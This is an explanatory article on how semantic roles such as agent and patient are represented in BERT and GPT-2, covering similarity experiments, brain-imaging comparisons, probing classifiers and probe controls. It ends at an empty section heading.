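# Where BERT and GPT-2 hold semantic role information: attention heads, hidden units and what their location shows

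## What are semantic roles, and which parts of BERT and GPT-2 could carry them?

A semantic role is the part a participant plays in the event a sentence describes. In "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent, the one who acts, and the author is the patient, the one acted on. Psycholinguists usually call this a "thematic role". Working out who did what to whom is one of the most basic steps in understanding a sentence, so researchers have asked whether language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text, do this too, and which of their internal parts hold the result. Much of this work studies BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both are much smaller than current models, but anyone can download them and inspect every number inside, and there is a large body of research on them.

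### Roles are not grammatical positions

The active sentence "the lawyer saved the author" and the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event. The lawyer is the agent in both, although the author is the grammatical subject of the passive. Swapping the nouns in the active sentence gives "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the same words and grammar but reverses the roles. The example comes from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses 94 sentences of this kind, each with its passive and its reversal. A system that registered only which words occur could not distinguish the original from its reversal, and one that registered only which noun is the subject would wrongly treat the original and its passive as different events.

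Verbs of giving bring in a further role, the recipient. In "John gave Mary a book", an example from Kuznetsov (2021), in *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme, meaning the thing that changes hands. All three keep their roles in "Mary was given a book by John". (Usage varies a little here. Denning and colleagues also test sentences about giving, and they call the person who receives something the patient.)

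The subject of a sentence isn't always the agent, even in the active voice. The window is the object in "John broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke", but it plays the same part in both. In *The Proposition Bank*, Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) counted how often subjects are ag
s in a large set of Wall Street Journal articles. Leaving passives aside, they found that the agent-like participant, when the clause mentions one, is the subject 96.9% of the time. But only 79% of subjects are agent-like, and about 17% are patient-like. A program that called every subject an agent would therefore be right about four times in five on active clauses, without representing events at all. Participants in *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (*Cognition*, 2006) also rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects, and the objects as more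 patient-like.

### How linguists label roles

Linguists do not agree on how many roles there are, and researchers test models on collections of labelled text that follow different schemes. PropBank, which Palmer and colleagues built, avoids the dispute by numbering each verb's participants separately. Arg0 is generally the most agent-like participant and Arg1 the most patient-like. Higher numbers have no fixed meaning across verbs. For example, Arg2 is the instrument for "kick" and the source for "accept". FrameNet, which grew out of the linguist Charles Fillmore's work, instead defines roles by type of situation, or frame. It has more than 1,000 frames, each with its own participants, called frame elements. The cooking frame, for instance, has a Cook, a Food, a Container and a Heating_instrument.

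Sentences about buying and selling show what each scheme leaves out. In "Chuck bought a car from Jerry" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck", FrameNet labels Chuck the Buyer both times. These labels show that the event is the same, but not that Chuck is the agent of the first sentence and Jerry of the second. PropBank labels the subject of each sentence Arg0, which marks the agent but leaves the reader to work out who ends up with the car. Kuznetsov describes PropBank as the scheme closest to syntax and therefore easier to predict, which matters when interpreting a model's high score on it.

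The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that agent and patient are clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles, rather than single categories. Levin (2019) lists these properties in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*. Agent properties include acting on purpose, being sentient, causing a change in something else, and moving relative to another participant. Patient properties include undergoing a change of state, being causally affected, and staying still while something else moves. The participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject, and the one with the most patient properties becomes the object. Participants can fit a role to different degrees. The subject of "assassinate" has every agent property, while the subject of "see" is sentient but need not act on purpose or cause anything. The object of "frighten" has properties from both lists,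 since it feels something and changes state.

Levin also reports weaknesses in Dowty's proposal: the properties overlap, because only a sentient being can act on purpose, and it is not always clear what Dowty meant by some of them. If Dowty is right, a model may have several partly independent signals for purpose, sentience and change that tend to occur together, rather than a single "agent" signal.

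### Why the test sentences have to be reversible

Given the words "chewed", "bone" and "dog" in any order, a reader knows that the dog did the chewing. *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022) tested how often people can guess correctly this way. The researchers cut clauses from natural text down to a verb and two nouns, removed word order and any endings that would give away the answer, and asked people which noun did the action. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. The researchers conclude that people need grammar to recover the agent and patient in at most 10–15% of sentences. That figure may still be too high for English, because the experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the transitive clauses in the sample, and forms such as "I"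 and "them" show their grammatical case. With pronouns included, the researchers estimate that English word order is redundant about 95% of the time.

They then gave a similar task to a small neural network. Its input was a fixed list of numbers for each word, the same list whatever sentence the word came from, with the two nouns in random order. Its median accuracy at picking the subject was 87% across texts in 30 languages, and between 82% and 91% on the three English collections. That network never saw a sentence. So if a classifier reads agents and patients out of BERT with 90% accuracy on newspaper text, the result may show only that BERT holds the meanings of the words. (The comparison is rough, since most role-labelling tasks have more than two possible answers.)

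In a reversible sentence, either participant could plausibly be the agent, so only the grammar distinguishes the roles. Sentences about two people or two animals tend to be reversible. For example, "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". But Mahowald and colleagues give "Johnson deployed troops" as a sentence whose roles are obvious even though both nouns are animate. Even in "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer may be a slightly more plausible agent. Pairing each sentence with its reversal mostly corrects for such preferences, because a preference that helps on one sentence hurts on the other.

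The control relies on sentences whose roles depend on grammar alone. These are uncommon in the text that models learn from, so a model could predict words well while handling them badly. Mahowald and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained on scrambled word order lost only a few percentage points on many language tasks, and suggest that redundancy would make this unsurprising. A model that fails on reversible sentences is therefore failing to derive roles from grammar, but it may still get roles right in ordinary prose.

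### One sentence through one layer

BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a learned list of numbers and adds a second list that depends on the token's position. The sum is the token's first hidden state. In the small versions of BERT and GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers, each of which is a hidden unit.

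At this stage the hidden state of "lawyer" reflects the word and its place in the sentence, and nothing about its neighbours. Attention, the next step, takes no account of word order by itself, so without the position numbers BERT could not distinguish "the lawyer saved the author" from "the author saved the lawyer".

Each layer then has two stages. The attention stage moves information between tokens, and its working parts are the attention heads. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers in these models. To update "saved", the head compares the query of "saved" with the key of every token by taking their dot product, that is, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It divides each of these scores by a constant and turns them into attention weights,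 which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally it adds together the value vectors of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Here d_k is 64, so the head divides by 8. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors grow large, which pushes the softmax into a range where training makes little progress. The softmax itself raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

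Suppose a head is updating "saved" and, after the division, its scores are 2 for "lawyer", 1 for "saved" itself and 0 for "author". (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other tokens.) The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to about 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for "saved" is 0.67 times the value vector of "lawyer", plus 0.24 times that of "saved", plus 0.09 times that of "author".

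One such pattern cannot show whether the head follows the agent or the subject, since the lawyer is both. In the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", the lawyer is the agent but the author is the subject, so a head that follows agents would still give "lawyer" the largest weight, while one that follows subjects would give it to "author". The weights only set how much the head copies from each token, and the value vectors determine what it copies.

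Each layer has twelve heads. The model joins their twelve outputs of 64 numbers into one vector of 768, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the existing hidden state of "saved". The second stage, the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to an inner layer of 3,072, applies a simple function that suppresses most negative values, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it to the hidden state. The inner layer is four times as wide as the hidden state, the same ratio as in the original transformer, which used 2,048 and 512. Apart from some rescaling along the way, the result is the hidden state that enters the next layer.

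Research papers use "neuron" for both hidden units and the numbers in that inner layer. Here, "feed-forward neuron" means only a number in the inner layer.

| Part | What it is | Per layer | In all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | One number in a token's hidden state | 768 | 9,216 |
| Feed-forward neuron | One number in the inner layer of the feed-forward block | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Attention head | A component that weights the other tokens and copies from them | 12 | 144 |

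Hidden units and feed-forward neurons take a separate value for every token. A head produces a weight for every pair of tokens, which makes it a natural place to look for a relation such as the one between a verb and its agent. These parts share information, because heads compute their weights from hidden states and add their output back into them. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so anything that the hidden state of "lawyer" contains about the saving must have come through a head.

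### How BERT and GPT-2 differ

The small versions of the two models are nearly the same size, with 110 million parameters in BERT and 117 million in GPT-2, and they share the layout in the table. They differ in their training tasks. BERT learns to recover randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides and to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. GPT-2 learns only to predict the next token from the ones before it. None of these tasks involves role labels, so whatever the models hold about agents and patients is a by-product of this training.

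BERT and GPT-2 use attention differently because their training tasks differ. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, earlier or later. GPT-2 must not see the words it has to predict, so it applies a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that token a weight of exactly 0. In the worked example, "author" comes after "saved", so GPT-2 would mask it, and the remaining weights would become about 0.73 for "lawyer" and 0.27 for "saved".

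The mask also affects which hidden state can represent a whole sentence. In GPT-2, only the last token's hidden state can draw on all the words, so Denning and colleagues use the full stop as their summary token. For BERT, they use the special marker that starts every input. The mask also limits what researchers can test in GPT-2's attention heads.

### Three meanings of "carry"

Saying that a part of a model carries semantic roles can mean that the roles can be decoded from it, that they mainly determine which inputs it represents as similar, or that the model's output depends on them. Each meaning needs a different experiment, because a part may carry roles in one sense but not in another.

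Roles are decodable from a part of the model if a probe can read them there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal numbers while the model stays fixed. Kuznetsov explains that researchers keep probes simple so that a good score reflects what the model already holds, not what the probe learned in training.

Dominating the similarity structure is a stronger requirement than being decodable. Sentences with the same roles must have more similar hidden states than sentences with opposite roles, even when the opposite-role sentences are more alike in syntax. "The lawyer saved the author" would have to be closer to "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to "The author saved the lawyer." If ten of the 768 hidden units tracked roles and the rest tracked vocabulary and syntax, a probe could decode the roles from those ten, but they would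 hardly affect a similarity score computed over all 768. Denning and colleagues therefore tested both decodability and similarity, and found that several of BERT's attention heads separated the roles well, while hidden units barely did.

Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Kuznetsov warns that a model may hold linguistic information in readable form and not use it when it solves a task. A head could put most of its weight on the agent in every sentence while later layers made no use of what it copied. Testing whether the model depends on a component requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means switching the component off to see what the model can no longer do. But if BERT predicts words less well without a certain head, the loss could come from some other function of that head. To tie the head to roles, ablation has to harm predictions that depend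 on who did what to whom much more than it harms others.

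## Are sentences with the same roles represented as similar?

In the first of their two experiments, Denning and colleagues found that syntax shapes the similarity between hidden states more than semantic roles do. This held in all four models they tested: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 (Meta, 7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (Adept, 8 billion parameters). Their 2024 conference paper presents the result for BERT and GPT-2 and mentions the two larger models in a footnote, and their longer 2025 version gives the figures for all four.

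### Four versions of each sentence

The experiment compares each of the 94 active sentences, called base sentences, with its passive, its reversal and two versions that use near-synonyms. These four versions change the roles, the syntax, both or neither.

| Version | Example | Roles | Syntax | Nouns and verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active | Near-synonyms |
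| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
| Reversal | The author saved the lawyer | Opposite | Active | Same |
| Opposite | The attorney was rescued by the writer | Opposite | Passive | Near-synonyms |

The most important comparison is between the passive and the reversal. Both keep the nouns and verb of the base sentence and put "author" before "lawyer", so neither vocabulary nor noun order should make one more similar to the base than the other. The synonym and opposite versions are controls, meant to be the most and least similar to the base, respectively.

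For each sentence, the researchers took the summary token's hidden state at every layer. (In the two larger models, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.) They normalised each hidden unit by subtracting its average over a large collection of English sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a few units with very large values on every sentence could determine all the scores.

They compared the resulting lists of numbers by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths:

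$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. (The researchers also applied a Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1 so that averages are less biased. It does not change which of two scores is higher.)

### Models favour the reversal, people the passive

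In every model, the reversal was more similar to the base than the passive was. The table shows which version was closer to the base in each comparison, with the z statistic in brackets.

| Comparison | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive or reversal | Reversal (8.34) | Reversal (8.23) | Reversal (6.86) | Reversal (7.14) | Passive (9.27) |
| Synonym or opposite | Synonym (5.11) | Synonym (4.50) | Synonym (4.05) | Synonym (5.16) | Synonym (7.83) |
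| Passive or synonym | Passive (6.34) | Passive (8.19) | Passive (4.40) | Passive (3.48) | No difference (0.29) |
| Reversal or synonym | Reversal (8.41) | Reversal (8.33) | Reversal (7.05) | Reversal (7.00) | Synonym (8.96) |
| Passive or opposite | Passive (8.34) | Passive (8.33) | Passive (7.13) | Passive (6.47) | Passive (8.13) |
| Reversal or opposite | Reversal (8.41) | Reversal (8.32) | Reversal (7.85) | Reversal (7.85) | No difference (1.15) |

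The z values for the models come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 94 differences between two versions by size and checks whether the large ones mostly go the same way. With 94 sentences, z is at most about 8.42, reached only when every sentence shows the same preference, so BERT's 8.34 for the reversal over the passive is close to the maximum. Denning and colleagues estimate that a newly drawn sentence would show this preference 95–100% of the time in BERT, 88–98% in GPT-2, 77–91% in Llama 2 and 87–97% in Persimmon.

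An overall test also found that the four versions differed in their similarity to the base (Friedman χ² with 3 degrees of freedom: 223.0 for BERT, 243.2 for GPT-2, 119.7 for Llama 2 and 136.9 for Persimmon). All these figures are for the last layer, but the main finding holds across layers. The researchers wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone, so they left out models further trained on human preferences, such as chat models.

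To see how people judge the same sentences, the researchers recruited 120 participants through the University of California, Los Angeles, and dropped three whose responses were incomplete. The remaining 117 each rated the similarity of four sentence pairs on a slider from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Each pair contained a base sentence and one of its versions, and nobody saw the same base sentence twice. The researchers mixed in five unrelated pairs to hide the purpose of the study.

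People rated the passive about as similar to the base as the synonym version, and the reversal about as dissimilar as the opposite version. Their ratings were high for the same roles and low for opposite roles, and syntax and exact wording made little difference. The version accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in individual ratings (adjusted R² of 0.25). The ratings covered only 24 of the 94 sentence sets, but on those 24 the reversal was still the closer match to the base in all four models.

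The z values for people and for models differ in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because they come from different tests on different scales.

### The part played by shared words

In all four models, the synonym version came third in similarity to the base, behind both the reversal and the passive, although by meaning alone it should be the closest. Denning and colleagues suggest this is because the reversal and the passive repeat the base sentence's nouns and verb exactly, while the synonym version replaces them. Syntax can't explain why the reversal, "the author saved the lawyer", scored higher than the synonym version, "the attorney rescued the writer", because the two have the same syntax. The difference must come from the words, since only the synonym version keeps the roles of the base sentence.

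Shared nouns and verbs cannot explain why the reversal is more similar to the base sentence than the passive is, since both versions keep them. But the reversal has exactly the same words as the base sentence, while the passive adds "was" and "by". These extra words also move the full stop two places later, so GPT-2 adds a different position list to its summary token. BERT's summary token always comes first, so its position doesn't change. Some of what the experiment counts as syntax may therefore be overlap in small words or position. People saw the same extra words but gave them little weight.

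### What cosine similarity can hide

A low cosine between two sentences with the same roles does not mean that the roles are missing. Suppose a model described each sentence with just three numbers. The first is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one. The second is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is. The third is 3 for any sentence that uses these particular words. Then:

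- the base is (3, 1, 3)
- the passive is (−3, 1, 3)
- the reversal is (3, −1, 3).

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 19, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 19. For the base and the passive, the dot product is −9 + 1 + 9 = 1, which gives a cosine of about 0.05. For the base and the reversal, it is 9 − 1 + 9 = 17, which gives about 0.89. By this measure, the base is nearly the same as the reversal and almost unrelated to the passive. Yet the second number alone is enough to identify the agent correctly every time.

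In general, let s, r and w be the sizes of the syntax, role and word numbers. The dot product with the base is −s² + r² + w² for the passive and s² − r² + w² for the reversal. The word term is the same in both, so the passive scores higher only if r is larger than s. This means the experiment tests whether roles are more prominent than syntax in the hidden state, but it cannot show that roles are absent.

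Raising the word number in the example to 5 and giving the synonyms their own fourth number, instead of having them share the third, reproduces the full order that Denning and colleagues found. The cosines with the base are then about 0.94 for the reversal, 0.49 for the passive, 0.29 for the synonym version and −0.29 for the opposite version. (Real synonyms overlap in meaning, so this exaggerates how much changing the words lowers the cosine.) The order stays the same when the role number is 0, so a model with a weak but perfectly reliable role signal would produce the same ranking as a model with no role signal.

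This is because any two versions in the design that differ in roles also differ in syntax or vocabulary. The researchers' second experiment, which uses sentences about giving, compares same-role and opposite-role pairs that differ in syntax by similar amounts. Roles had no consistent effect on cosine similarity there either.

### Can one token stand for a sentence?

The use of a summary token is easy to criticize. BERT is trained to predict from [CLS] whether one passage followed another, and GPT-2 uses the hidden state of a full stop to predict how the next sentence begins. Neither task does much to make agents and patients prominent in those tokens' hidden states.

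Denning and colleagues ran two checks, neither of which changed the overall pattern. In one, they replaced the summary token with the average of all the tokens' hidden states (mean pooling). In the other, they used the verb's hidden state in BERT, which can include information from both nouns. They also cite earlier studies that found information about meaning in tokens such as [CLS].

These checks make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of [CLS] or the full stop. They do less to rule out the possibility that BERT stores roles in the hidden states of the nouns. Suppose BERT adds an "agent" pattern to the hidden state of whichever noun is the agent, and a "patient" pattern to the other. In the base sentence "lawyer" gets the agent pattern and "author" the patient pattern, and in the reversal they swap. Mean pooling would average the same two words and the same two patterns in both cases,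 so it would miss this role information even if it were strong. Denning and colleagues accept that other tokens may hold role information and leave the question to later work.

GPT-2 can store less role information in nouns' hidden states than BERT can. In "the lawyer saved the author", its causal mask prevents the hidden state of "lawyer" from including information about the verb, so that state cannot contain the lawyer's role in the saving. The hidden state of "author" can contain the author's role because the verb comes before it.

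### Comparing models with brain activity

The human ratings also pose a problem, because people were asked to judge similarity, while the researchers measured the models' internal numbers instead of asking them for ratings. Denning and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say that equivalent measurements in people would have required brain imaging. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) did use brain imaging in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, though with different sentences and mostly different models.

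Thirty people read 108 sentences in a powerful (7-tesla) MRI scanner, which tracked brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each sentence appeared four times, and occasional questions checked that participants were reading for meaning. *When word order matters* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports scanning 39 people and excluding seven for scoring below 70% on the questions and two for moving their heads too much.

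The sentences form six sets of 18, with many words shared within each set. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of its other sentences add details or replace a word, and others swap the participants, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, and in 918 of them both sentences come from the same set. These pairs are the difficult ones, because a system can't tell their sentences apart by topic. Some differ by a role swap and others only in details or a single word, so the correlations below don't describe role swaps alone.

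The researchers used representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar each model's two representations were. They then correlated the two sets of scores, controlling for differences in sentence length. A positive correlation means that pairs with similar representations in a model also tend to produce similar brain activity.

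The study tested eight transformers. Its main figure averages the results of five that the researchers had specified in advance: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an embedding model from OpenAI. GPT-2 is not among the five, and BERT appears only through SentBERT, a version with further training to compare sentences. For contrast, the study included three kinds of model that are not transformers:

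- The word average takes a fixed list of numbers for each word and averages them, ignoring word order.
- VerbNet-CN sorts the words of a sentence into eight categories, including verb, agent, patient and theme. It then compares agent with agent, patient with patient and so on. Verbs count most, followed by agents, patients and themes.
- AMR-Smatch turns each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom and counts how many connections two graphs share.

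On the 918 pairs from the same set, the correlations with activity in the brain's language network were as follows.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| AMR-Smatch | 0.047 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 |

The negative values come from sentence pairs built by swapping the participants. The swap keeps most of the words, so the word average gives these pairs a very high similarity, while the brain responds to them rather differently. The transformers did much better than the word average but still gave swapped pairs too high a similarity. VerbNet-CN outperformed the transformers by 0.115, and the difference between VerbNet-CN and AMR-Smatch was not statistically significant.

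Across all 5,778 pairs, this contrast almost disappears. Every model correlated positively with brain activity. The correlations for the transformers and the word average differed by only 0.001, and those for VerbNet-CN and the transformers by 0.009, though AMR-Smatch was 0.043 ahead of VerbNet-CN. In most of these pairs, the two sentences have different topics, so word meanings alone are enough to tell them apart. This fits *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, which earlier traced most of the match between language models and brain activity to the meanings of content words and little to word order. Results on ordinary text can therefore make a model look more brainlike than it is on sentences whose meaning depends on structure.

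The study also addresses the two worries about Denning and colleagues' method. Fodor and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different similarity measure and got similar results, so cosine alone doesn't explain the results. Several of their transformers, such as SentBERT, are designed to produce one list of numbers for a whole sentence, which makes them a better test than GPT-2's representation of a full stop. On the 918 pairs, every transformer except DefSent had a negative correlation, and DefSent's also became negative once the researchers controlled for activity in the visual cortex.

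The brain results support only limited conclusions, though. The correlations are small, partly because scans are noisy. All 108 sentences are in the active voice, so swapping roles always swaps grammatical positions too. The study can therefore show that the brain is sensitive to structure, but not whether it responds to agents or to subjects. Denning and colleagues used passive sentences to separate the two.

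In a separate task, 502 online participants rated the similarity of the same sentences, and on the 918 pairs their ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity. Fodor and colleagues think this may be because the raters compared many near-identical sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time. But if human judgements and human brain activity can differ this much, a gap between human judgements and a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model differs from people internally. This weakens the human comparison in Denning and colleagues' experiment, but not the finding that syntax outweighs roles in the models.

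A reviewer of *When word order matters* objected that a low correlation does not necessarily mean transformers fail to encode structure, since their hidden states may also represent many other things. The three-number example illustrates the same point. Fodor and colleagues accept the objection and write that their results do not show that transformers lack role information.

Their own data support this. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 on the 918 pairs. The correlation reached 0.661 for the similarity scores computed from the five transformers and 0.683 for VerbNet-CN. GPT-4 is also a transformer, and it assigned the roles that VerbNet-CN relies on.

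## Can a trained classifier read roles from the hidden states?

A probe, or trained classifier, can detect role information that is too weak to affect cosine similarity. On ordinary text, probes identify roles from the hidden states of BERT's word tokens with scores above 90 out of 100. But when Denning and colleagues trained a classifier on summary tokens for reversible sentences, its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

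### Edge probing on ordinary text

Most probing of semantic roles dates from 2019 to 2022, and much of it follows edge probing, a method that Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). Edge probing treats a linguistic task as labelling a link, or "edge", between two stretches of text. For semantic roles, these are the verb and one of its participants. In a sentence about eating strawberry ice cream, the probe receives the hidden states of "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and should output the PropBank label Arg1. The researchers mark both stretches in advance, so the probe doesn't have to find them.

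The probe combines each token's hidden states from all layers into a weighted sum. It then pools these sums into one vector for each of the two stretches of text, joins the two vectors and passes them through a small neural network, which gives a probability for each possible label. The probe receives only the hidden states of tokens in the two stretches, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those states.

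Words alone often indicate a role, so the researchers also trained the same probe on the model's word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The table compares the F1 scores for the hidden states and the word vectors. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The study tested OpenAI's 2018 model GPT, not its successor GPT-2.

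| Labels | GPT, words only | GPT, full model | BERT, words only | BERT, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core roles (Arg0, Arg1 and so on) | 65.1 | 92.0 | 74.9 | 93.6 |
| Other roles (such as purpose or cause) | 73.9 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 85.9 |
| Proto-role properties, news text | 79.2 | 83.1 | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| Proto-role properties, web text | 82.2 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 83.8 |

The last two rows test proto-role properties of the kind Dowty proposed, such as whether a participant is aware of the event or changes state. Context helps much less with these than with core roles. For BERT, it closes about three quarters of the gap between the word-only score and 100 on core roles, but only a third on proto-role properties in news text and about a ninth in web text. Tenney and colleagues point out that core roles are closely tied to syntax, and conclude that these models encode syntax more than higher-level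 meaning. A probe that detects that "lawyer" is the subject of an active verb has most of the information it needs to assign the label Arg0, so the score of 93.6 may largely measure grammar.

Much of that grammar is also local. On core roles, a simple network in the study that combined each word with the two words on either side of it reached 80–90% of the performance of ELMo, an older kind of language model that is not a transformer.

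### Which layers the roles appear in

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to compare BERT's layers. Their first measure is the set of weights in the probe's weighted sum:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s_\ell\,h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token i at layer ℓ, the weights $s_\ell$ add up to 1, and γ scales the total. The probe learns these weights, so a large weight suggests that its layer is useful for the task.

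Their second measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. The gain in F1 shows how much each new layer helps. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 10, 6 and 2 points and later layers add nothing, weighting each layer by its gain gives (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 18, or about 1.6. This is the average layer at which the probe starts to get an example right.

By both measures, parts of speech come first, then phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The paper's title refers to older language software, which processed text in roughly this order. The order is broadly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

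But the two measures point to different layers. In the 24-layer version, for many tasks, most of the gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights are in layers 9 to 20. The researchers think this is because shallow statistics are enough to guess many easy cases in the early layers, while hard cases need later layers. If so, the layer where roles seem to appear depends partly on how many easy sentences the test contains.

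The order also holds only on average. For "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers label Toronto as a place. Once probes on later layers label it as the Arg1 of "smoked", the entity label changes to organisation, which fits the sports team. Here the role seems to determine the entity type, although identifying the type is usually the easier task.

Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a verb's hidden state shows which roles are filled in its sentence. For "saved" in "the lawyer saved the author", the correct answer is Arg0 and Arg1. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of hidden units, scored 85.7 F1 on BERT. A probe that learned a weight for each layer put most of the weight on layers 6 to 10 of 12.

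This task doesn't require knowing who did what to whom, because "the author saved the lawyer" has the same two roles. A probe trained on verbs also did poorly on nouns that imply an event, such as "writer". It scored 63.3, below the 68.5 of a probe trained on nouns using a version of the model with random weights. BERT therefore doesn't seem to store roles in the same format for every kind of word.

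Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, found that the labelling scheme also substantially changes the results of role probing in multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages. A claim that roles are in a particular layer therefore holds only for the labelling scheme used to test it.

### Control tasks and untrained models

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "author" gets the label "verb", then "verb" is the correct answer wherever "author" occurs. The model cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy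 on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this with parts of speech in ELMo. "Network" in the table means a probe with one inner layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 inner units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 inner units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

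The edge probe is also a small neural network, so the same caution applies to its scores. However, its word-only baseline largely serves as a control task. The probe could memorise words just as easily in that baseline, where it reached 74.9 on core roles in BERT, so the other 18.7 points must come from context.

Control tasks also have a weakness. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task gives each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for a control task, but not for language. The same applies to roles, since "author" can be an agent in one sentence and a patient in the next. A control task can detect a probe that memorises words, but not one that learns to work out roles from simpler information, such as a word's position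 and neighbours.

Testing on an untrained model helps to detect the second kind of probe. Researchers keep the real labels but randomise the model's weights. The hidden states still reflect the words and their surroundings, but the model has learned nothing about language. Conia and Navigli's linear probe scored 72.8 on an untrained BERT, perhaps because most verbs have an Arg0 or an Arg1 and the probe learned to guess these common labels. It scored 85.7 on the trained BERT, so training BERT accounts for only 12.9 of those points. A non-linear probe scored higher on both the trained model (89.4) and the untrained one (75.9). The gap of 13.5 points is close to the linear probe's 12.9, so most of the improvement came from the probe.

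Uneven labels are a problem in newer data too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which switches off role-selective neurons in models of several sizes, reports that 55.8% of the roles in its validation set are themes. A classifier that always answered "theme" would therefore be right more than half the time on that set.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, describes selectivity as a check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in a study of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One control gives all hidden states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each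 position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control. Similar controls could be useful for role probes, which might rely on position because English agents usually come first.

### Swapping subjects and objects

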